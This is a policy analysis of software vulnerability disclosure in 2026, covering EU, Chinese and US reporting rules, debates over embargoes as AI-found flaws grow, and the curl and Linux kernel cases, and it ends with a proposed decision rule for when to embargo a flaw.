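The Act lets the first response team delay passing a report to other countries. Some companies and member states had feared during the negotiations that sensitive details would spread across Europe, and Ruohonen and Timmers trace this exception to that dispute. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) now sets the conditions. The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, restrictions such as Traffic Light Protocol labels must be insufficient, and at least one of the following must be true:

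- The manufacturer expects a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough to build an attack, particularly one that an unskilled attacker could carry out.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect themselves without the full report.
- The team is acting as the trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. It can then wait until the parties agree to share.

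On the evening of October 20, PHP's fix was less than a day away, so a team holding a report about PHP could have relied on the 72-hour condition. The condition for coordinated disclosure applies only when the team itself is the intermediary, so an embargo run by a foundation, an AI company or CERT/CC would not qualify. This gives organisers a reason to add a European response team to the group early, so that others can be kept out.

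A team may also withhold reports from another team if it doubts that team's security, or stop using the reporting platform if someone has broken into it. The Commission evidently thinks official recipients can leak too. These grounds do not postpone the manufacturer's own 24-hour deadline. ENISA can lose full access only at the 72-hour stage, and only if the manufacturer indicates that one of three special circumstances applies, such as an imminent high risk from spreading the information.

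Ruohonen and Timmers, writing before the Commission set its conditions, worried that the Act's grounds were loose enough to allow delay in most cases. The new conditions are tighter, since most of them stop applying when a fix arrives. Some manufacturers may still report too little, because they judge for themselves whether the evidence of exploitation is reliable. The Act says that reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason to stay quiet.

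### Open-source projects

Libsatchel's three volunteers have no reporting duty. Under the Commission's guidance, free software is not normally "placed on the market", even if it has a donation link or its developers offer paid support. A company that charges for a product containing Libsatchel is a manufacturer, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the company must report a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. This should prevent hundreds of reports about one library from companies that have seen no attacks.

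The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that support a project without selling it. Stewards must have a security policy and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that they are exempt from the fines that manufacturers can face. Their reporting duty begins on December 11, 2027, so the PHP Foundation would not have owed a report in October 2026 even if it counts as a steward.

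From the same date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This should help projects like Libsatchel, whose downstream users sometimes fix their own copies without telling anyone. It will also send more reports to maintainers, many of whom already have too many.

### The first three months

The reporting platform opened on the day the duty began, and ENISA published its address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. In late August, Eclipse Foundation's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space*, a mailing-list message, mistakenly told open-source stewards that the duty would apply to them too from September 11. The mistake was easy to make because ENISA's July factsheet had described the stewards' duty without giving it a separate date.

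Companies must type each report into a web form because the platform cannot yet accept reports directly from their software (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A report sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid. In mid-October, ENISA acknowledged that the 72-hour counter started at the early warning instead of when the company became aware, so it could mark a report overdue too soon. ENISA upgraded the platform on November 4.

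Outsiders cannot yet judge whether vendors' reports help, or even tell whether a vendor filed one about PHP2Shell. ENISA's first report on trends in these filings is due by September 2028.

The Digital Omnibus, a proposed EU law, would create a single entry point for the incident reports that companies now file under several laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the CRA among the affected laws. Companies would have less paperwork during an emergency, but one system would hold more information that attackers want.

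### China's two-day rule

Under Chinese rules in force since September 1, 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no fix exists. The ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and the national response team. So if a Chinese manufacturer joins an embargo group and finds that its products have the flaw, the Chinese government may know about it within two days.

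The rules also bar finders from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they have assessed the need to do so with the maker and reported to the authorities. Finders also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore tell Apache about a flaw in Log4j, but probably not CERT/CC, which makes none of the affected products. This makes it harder for a foreign coordinator to identify everyone affected by a flaw that a Chinese researcher finds.

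Alibaba Cloud's treatment after Log4Shell shows that the ministry expects early notice. The company followed coordinated disclosure practice by reporting the flaw to Apache, but the ministry learned of it 15 days later, on December 9, from another organisation. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform because the company had not told it promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

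Alibaba's suspension was mild, and the two-day rule may not have applied, since Log4j was not Alibaba's product and the rules only encourage reports from finders who did not make the product. But any Chinese company that finds a flaw in foreign code now has a strong reason to tell the ministry at about the same time as the maintainers.

### The United States

No general US law requires a finder or a vendor to tell the government about an unpatched flaw. A 2022 law directs CISA to collect reports of serious incidents from operators of critical infrastructure, but those reports cover attacks, not unpatched flaws. CISA also coordinates the disclosure of flaws that people choose to report to it, warns the public, and keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It created the list in 2021 with an order requiring civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates.

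CISA's list serves a different purpose from the EU's reports. According to Ruohonen and Timmers, CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and clear instructions for dealing with it. The entry is public and normally appears after a fix or workaround exists, while a European report is confidential and may come well before. CISA also counts attempted attacks, including those on honeypots, so the traffic Amazon recorded on October 17 could have qualified as exploitation of the PHP flaws. The European definition requires that an attacker has actually exploited the flaw, so a failed attempt would probably not count. Whether a European manufacturer has broken the law could therefore depend on what counts as exploitation, which Lorenc and Adermann dispute.

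The June 2026 executive order on AI, which created Gold Eagle, added a place to report AI-found flaws that have no fix yet, but it did not require anyone to report them. No law required the PHP responders to brief governments either, though OpenAI's plan for critical flaws now includes briefing governments.

### Flaws that the US government keeps

A government that learns of a flaw may want to use it. The US decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of agencies, including the intelligence services and the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against how many people depend on the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. It also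 considers the effect on companies and foreign relations. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it normally reviews the decision every year. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can prevent disclosure.

Public figures on government disclosure are limited. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest included some that vendors had fixed first. The figure does not show how long the agency used flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the others were. A later government report counted 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years, so the government sometimes holds a flaw for a while before disclosing it. The report did not give the number still withheld.

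AI weakens the case for governments keeping flaws secret. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, as RAND estimated from its private collection in 2017, an annual review is reasonable. But one reading of Samba's experience suggests a rate of 0.04 a week, which means about an 87% chance that somebody else finds the flaw within a year. Intelligence agencies may hold flaws in products that fewer people search, but for popular open-source code a yearly review now looks much too slow.

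### Is early notice worth the risk?

Governments run many of the systems that a flaw exposes, and they can reach operators who would ignore a stranger's email. On the evening of October 20, the day before PHP's release, CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, published *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). It advised organisations to find their PHP applications, prepare to patch and consider taking exposed systems off the public network. The advice was useful even though CERT-EU had no technical details to offer and cited only PHP's public announcement and social media posts. An agency that had known the release date a few days earlier could have prepared better instructions without learning how the attack worked.

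An agency may not act on a report it receives, however. The Dutch national team, for example, refused to follow up the report about forged email.

The strongest support for the worry that a state will use the flaws reported to it comes from China. Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based attackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and considered the reporting rules a likely reason. A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced ways that reports to the ministry could reach bodies connected to China's intelligence service. The increase fits the timing of the rules, but attackers also find flaws themselves and buy them, so it does not prove that the flaws came from the ministry's files.

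The best-known loss happened in the United States. The NSA had reportedly kept the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry worm secret for years, and warned Microsoft after learning that someone had obtained its attack tool. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft's patch and a month before the worm. No vendor had reported the flaw to the NSA, so the case is evidence of how well states guard secrets but not of how they use vendors' reports. Defensive agencies are also targets. In early 2024, attackers broke into CISA through flaws in Ivanti products, and CISA took two systems offline.

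For most embargoes, the sensible compromise is to tell defensive agencies the affected products, the release date and any workaround a few days ahead, but withhold the exploit. The EU's rule interferes little with an embargo because it applies only once attackers are using the flaw. China's rule also covers flaws that nobody is using yet, so organisers have to plan for it. Before a company joins, they can ask which governments it must inform and how quickly. If a member falls under China's two-day rule, organisers can put the legal deadline after publication by telling the member less than two days before release. However, its customers then have less time to prepare, and the member can still report sooner than the law requires.

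## Which flaws should be embargoed and which fixed in the open?

If there is no embargo, the question of which governments a member must inform does not arise. During 2026 a growing number of open-source maintainers argued for dropping embargoes, at least for flaws that AI models find. Others, many of whom package or defend software that someone else wrote, replied that without advance notice their users would face attacks before they had a fix to install.

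### The arguments for working in public

Jacob Bachmeyer gave the simplest version of this argument in an April reply to Stanley on the oss-security list. Bachmeyer wrote that anyone who asks a language model a similar question should expect a similar answer, so maintainers should treat flaws found this way as "already publicly known". In May, Bachmeyer added that maintainers should refuse embargoes on such flaws and write the patch in public. Secrecy slows repairs, Bachmeyer argued, and maintainers cannot know who else used the same tool and kept quiet. In Stanley's thread, Willy Tarreau, who created the HAProxy load balancer and also works on the Linux kernel, described already working this way more and more often. Tarreau removes unneeded details from the message that accompanies a fix, then merges and releases the fix.

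A participant posting as ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected the poster was a machine promoting a product, but the objection is reasonable whoever wrote it.

Bachmeyer's premise is too broad. One of Stanley's colleagues pointed out that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. The evidence on rediscovery is also mixed. Popular projects receive many duplicate reports, but a test of three models showed very little overlap. Rediscovery happens without AI too. According to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), at least six researchers independently found the same Windows flaw in 2009. The number of people searching a piece of code probably matters more than whether they use AI,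 so Bachmeyer's argument fits PHP much better than Libsatchel. It also doesn't help distributors who need time. Stanley settled on a milder position, continuing to remind colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports but used to owe security researchers a prompt answer and public credit. They owed this because researchers told them about the flaw and kept quiet until a fix could ship. Valsorda thinks that neither the knowledge nor the silence is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The hard part is working out which of a model's findings are real.

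Valsorda concedes in a footnote that freely available models are one to three months behind the best ones, and a two-week embargo fits inside that gap. This weakens the point about keeping quiet. Valsorda also suspects that attackers have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones, in which case a maintainer who confirms a flaw in public has done that work for them. An experiment by the security company Aisle, quoted on jericho.blog, suggests how much this helps. All eight of the small, cheap models that Aisle tried recognised a FreeBSD flaw that Claude Mythos had found, but only after Aisle had picked out the relevant code.

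Josh Bressers took the strongest position in May, writing on the blog Open Source Security (2026) that "The age of security embargoes is over" and asking how a project would know whom to coordinate with. In October Bressers argued more narrowly for making low- and medium-severity reports public. Open-source code is licensed "as is", so volunteers who find secret work exhausting may decline it, and may tell a company that demands an urgent fix to pay for one. Bressers admits that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and calls the predictions speculation.

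Bressers is right about what volunteers owe, but that does not reduce the harm to users. For distributors, Bressers's advice amounts to being ready for critical flaws without notice. Bressers suggests that companies could pay projects to make flaws less painful for them, but doubts that this would work for very large or very small projects.

### What curl changed

The curl project has gone further than most in acting on these arguments. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 the project wanted low- and medium-severity flaws reported in its public issue tracker, with only high and critical ones kept private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

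The immediate cause was overload, with about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed flaws awaiting publication, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* note of October 24, 2026. Working in public doesn't reduce the work each report needs, but Stenberg hopes more people will share it and expects better fixes. Whenever curl announces a batch of flaws, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches the fixes for omissions and similar mistakes, and the project would rather have that help before a release than after. The project can't ignore minor flaws, because the CVE Program has an appeals process and someone else would assign a CVE number.

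*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl's public process. A maintainer labels each suspected flaw for assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then rates it as no vulnerability, low or medium, and merges a fix as soon as one works. The CVE record and advisory appear only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. Until then, anyone who watches curl's repository can read about the flaw, but distributors that rely on the CVE catalogue aren't told. The severity labels also make the confirmed flaws easy to pick out. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit weaknesses, and therefore limits the practice to flaws that are "not terrible".

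Serious flaws still get an embargo. In the autumn, curl received a report of only its third flaw rated high since 2021, and the project moved its next release forward by a few weeks to October 14. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, gave the public the date and the CVE ID a week ahead, but no details. Curl's paying support customers and the Openwall list for distributions were to get more information before the release. Under curl's policy, the team writes such a fix in a private branch, tells the distributions no more than seven days before the release, and publishes the fix no more than 48 hours before it. This avoids a problem from 2023, when the distributions' list would not embargo flaws whose fixes were already public. The public notice was still a risk, because it gave attackers about as much information as the hint that led Chainguard to the PHP flaw in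 one night.

The new rule soon proved useful. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that on November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, rating one medium and 44 low. Under Anthropic's new deadlines, flaws of that severity would normally stay private for 45 days each. Keeping 45 minor flaws secret at once would have taken volunteers a lot of effort for little protection, especially since Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same flaws.

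### The arguments for coordination

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, has been the most prominent defender of embargoes. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed in finding and exploiting flaws cannot replace a process built on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026), apparently a Spanish version of Fox's article, argues in more detail that specialists still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software.

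All of that is true, but much of it could happen in public. The stronger argument is that distributors need time, though Red Hat has a commercial interest here because its customers pay for tested fixes. In practice, its position is fairly moderate. Under its rules, Red Hat shares details only with people essential to the fix, typically keeps embargoes under 30 days, and moves to publish immediately if the details leak.

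Space Rogue, a pseudonymous security specialist at Semgrep, makes the case for trust more angrily. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026) describes how Semgrep used less than a day's notice of a serious flaw to add protections to its product and prepare messages to customers. Another company then disclosed the flaw in a blog post roughly six hours before the vendor released its patch. The example supports embargoes, since a few hours of notice helped defenders, but it also supports fixing flaws in the open, since even an embargo that short did not hold.

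Douglas Bagnall of Samba made the best argument for coordination, in a reply to Stanley's thread. He argued that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. Unlike an appeal to trust, this argument holds even for flaws that are easy to find, and it directly concerns distributors. It is weaker when a capable attacker already knows about the flaw, which Bagnall acknowledges by limiting his concern to opportunistic, low-skill attacks. Such attacks can still be very numerous, as the traffic after PHP's release showed.

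Bagnall also doubted that every project needs the same process. Some engineers have the job of planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running private clouds, while their own workstations update curl automatically. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's remedy after the cohttp case, which was faster patching and releases. That suits the workstations, but it does much less for OpenStack and almost nothing for a router whose owner must wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

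### The Linux kernel and Copy Fail

The Linux kernel's developers fix security bugs promptly and in public, without announcing which ones matter. Greg Kroah-Hartman says they have worked this way since about 2005, apart from a period when they tried cooperating with linux-distros, the distributions' list. A reporter writes privately to the maintainers of the affected code and the kernel security team, who fix the bug and merge the fix into the public code. A separate group of volunteers normally assigns a CVE ID about a month after the fix reaches a public release, and copies the developer's description into the record. Kroah-Hartman wrote that "we don't coordinate anything except getting bugs fixed". Reporters may contact linux-distros once there is a fix, but he would prefer that they didn't.

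In spring 2026 the security company Theori used this process to report a flaw that lets any ordinary user of a Linux machine, even one working inside a container, take complete control of the machine. Theori's AI security service, Xint, later named the flaw Copy Fail. The dates come mostly from Red Hat's account.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 22 | Theori reported the flaw, and kernel developers fixed it in public code | Theori and the kernel developers |
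| April 22 | The kernel's CVE team published it as one of 100 new records | Anyone could read the fix, but the record did not describe an attack |
| April 25 | The CVE team gave it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 | As before |
| April 29 | Theori published a working exploit | Everybody, including Red Hat and the other distributions |
| May 4 | Red Hat released its first fix | |

Red Hat immediately published a way to reduce the risk from Copy Fail, but customers had to wait five days for the first fix. They had opened 1,132 support cases about the flaw by May 12, and the number later passed 1,300.

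Kroah-Hartman thought the distributions had received a signal, because this was one of the few CVEs that the kernel team had scored. Solar Designer, who runs Openwall, checked the records and found that the team had scored 168 CVEs that same Saturday, with the others rated between 7.1 and 9.8, so a distributor could not have picked out the dangerous one. Emily Shepherd complained that users could learn nothing about the threat from the CVE text, which describes a change to how the kernel handles memory during encryption. Shepherd accepted that a fix may need a vague description before publication, but objected to leaving the CVE record vague afterward.

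Others blamed Theori. The security researcher Will Dormann wrote that the company appeared to have told only the kernel developers, when the usual practice is to tell the major distributions too. On May 3, Sam James of the Gentoo distribution was still asking exactly what Theori had told the kernel team. This matters because the team could hardly have warned anyone about a danger it did not understand. Two people from Theori later discussed the decision on a podcast, and the episode notes, *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), say that "mistakes were made".

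Theori could have written to linux-distros once the fix was public, but the kernel's instructions discourage this and the list's own rules complicate it. The security company Qualys, which has long experience of reporting kernel flaws, had said in March that it would stop using the list for them because the list's policies and the kernel's were so different, although the list's members had given it valuable help. The kernel's process leaves reporters to decide whether to tell distributors, and they may know very little about how Linux reaches its users.

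Solar Designer proposed that the kernel team itself warn the list about a week before publication when it knows a flaw will attract attention. Red Hat's five days would have barely fit within that week. With 20 members and the illustrative leak rate used earlier, a week's notice adds about a 1% chance of a leak. The larger danger is that the fix is already public, so members would be keeping only its importance secret.

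The Dirty Frag flaw showed that danger a few days later. Hyunwoo Kim had found it, reported it to the kernel security team and agreed to an embargo. Brad Spengler, who often points out unannounced security fixes in Linux, linked to the change without comment. Another researcher worked out the flaw from the change and published an exploit on May 7, five days before the embargo was due to end. Red Hat describes this as a leak, but according to jericho.blog the researcher had no inside knowledge.

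The kernel's practice therefore covers every flaw but serves only some users. People who install each new kernel get the fix early, often before anyone has described the attack. Kroah-Hartman says the distributions should follow the project's stable releases. That is good advice where possible, but Red Hat reports that some organisations depend on applications that tend to break when the operating system changes. They pay a distributor to keep an older version working, and that distributor needs to know which few of the hundreds of fixes are urgent.

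### A decision rule

The arguments on both sides depend on how harmful the flaw is, how easily someone else can find it, how many parties must act, and whether users can protect themselves before a fix arrives. Extending the earlier leak model slightly shows how these factors trade off, again with illustrative numbers.

Suppose the fix takes T weeks to write and package. If the maintainers work in public, attackers know about the flaw for all T weeks, but users can apply a mitigation, such as switching off a feature, that prevents a share g of the harm. The exposure is then equivalent to (1 − g)·T unprotected weeks. If the maintainers use an embargo, users can do nothing, but attackers learn of the flaw only if someone leaks or rediscovers it. Write λ for the combined weekly rate of leaks and hostile rediscovery, which was r + n·m in the earlier model. The expected time during which attackers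 have the flaw is

E = T − (1 − exp(−λT))/λ

The last term is the average time the secret lasts, counting no further than T. The embargo leaves users less exposed when E is smaller than (1 − g)·T. The table uses the earlier rate of 0.07 for a group of 100 members and a rate of 0.15 for code that many people are searching.

| Weekly rate λ | Length T | Exposure under embargo, E | Embargo is better unless a mitigation prevents more than | The same, if working in public halves the time |
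|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2 weeks | 0.13 weeks | 93% | 87% |
| 0.07 | 10 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 72% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 2 weeks | 0.27 weeks | 86% | 73% |
| 0.15 | 10 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 52% | 4% |

In the model, a two-week embargo does less damage than an open fix unless the mitigation is very good. A ten-week embargo on heavily searched code does about as much damage as an open fix if secrecy doubles the repair time, so Bachmeyer's complaint about slow private work matters most in that case. The model overstates the harm of embargoes in one way, because it assumes that one attacker who knows a secret flaw does as much damage as all attackers do with a public one.

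Severity does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. It matters when weighing the time saved against the burden of keeping the secret, which is much the same for a trivial flaw as for a critical one. Each secret also takes up attention that the same people need for the others. If the coordinator in the earlier example, which leaked 15 secrets a week, moved 90% of its cases into the open, it would leak only one or two a week.

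These considerations suggest the following rule:

1. If attackers are using the flaw, or the details are public, don't start an embargo, and end any that exists. Publish a mitigation at once and the fix as soon as it works.
2. Otherwise, if the flaw is below high severity, fix it in public.
3. If it is high or critical but only one party has to act, or nearly all users update automatically, keep the fix private until the release and do without an embargo group.
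4. If several parties have to act, use an embargo, unless a simple mitigation would prevent nearly all of the harm. In that case publish the mitigation and finish the fix in the open.
5. Match the length to the ease of rediscovery. For much-searched code, or after a second party reports the flaw, keep the group small until a fix is nearly ready and then give everyone else two weeks or less. For obscure code, the embargo can last as long as the repair needs, up to the finder's deadline.

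The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Stenberg thinks reporters almost never understate a flaw, but even a well-meaning reporter can underrate one whose danger nobody yet knows. Nobody could exploit PHP's memory flaw in 2024, for example, so a team using curl's rule might have rated it medium and discussed it in public. Public pressure might have produced a fix much sooner, but if the work had stalled anyway, anyone could have given the discussion to a 2026 model and asked it for an exploit. It is safer to treat memory corruption that a stranger can trigger as high severity until somebody shows it is harmless.

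### Three flaws under the rule

**A minor bug in a library.** Suppose a scan finds that Libsatchel crashes when a program combines two rarely used options on a damaged archive. Stenberg describes many AI findings like this, which depend on sequences that real programs are unlikely to use. The maintainers check that the crash doesn't corrupt memory and then open a public issue. Their automated tests run normally, anyone can review the change, and the distributions pick it up with the next release. An attacker might have a few weeks to use the bug but would gain little beyond crashing an oddly configured program. The maintainers should still publish the CVE record soon after merging the fix, to close the gap that curl leaves.

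**A critical flaw in a language runtime.** An embargo was right for PHP2Shell because the flaw was critical, close to 100 vendors had to prepare, and web filters gave only partial protection. Telling the distributions only in the last days also roughly followed the rule, but the weeks before that did not. By late August several companies had reported the flaw, so the organisers had good reason to expect another finder at any time. From then on they needed an emergency patch ready to release within hours, even one that broke some extensions, alongside the better fix. Most sites would probably have preferred broken extensions to an attack.

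The developers of a smaller runtime may not know who needs advance notice. In May, the developers of Wasmtime, a runtime for the portable WebAssembly format, discussed this problem in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2026). One proposed inviting users to join a private announcement list, open to anyone with a plausible production use. This would reach companies that no distribution serves, but the loose membership test makes days of notice more sensible than weeks.

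**A flaw that attackers are already using.** If attackers begin breaking into servers through Libsatchel on day 12, four weeks before the planned release, the maintainers should publish that day and tell administrators to stop unpacking files from strangers. No distribution will have a package ready, but waiting would protect only the attackers. The decision is harder when the evidence is weak and the fix is nearly finished, as it was for PHP on October 20, because an announcement then exposes everyone and gains only a few hours. Even then, many operators could protect themselves without a patch by taking their sites offline. Once the Libsatchel flaw is public, the distributions can work in the open, and each should release its package as soon as it is ready, because waiting for the others no longer keeps the flaw secret.
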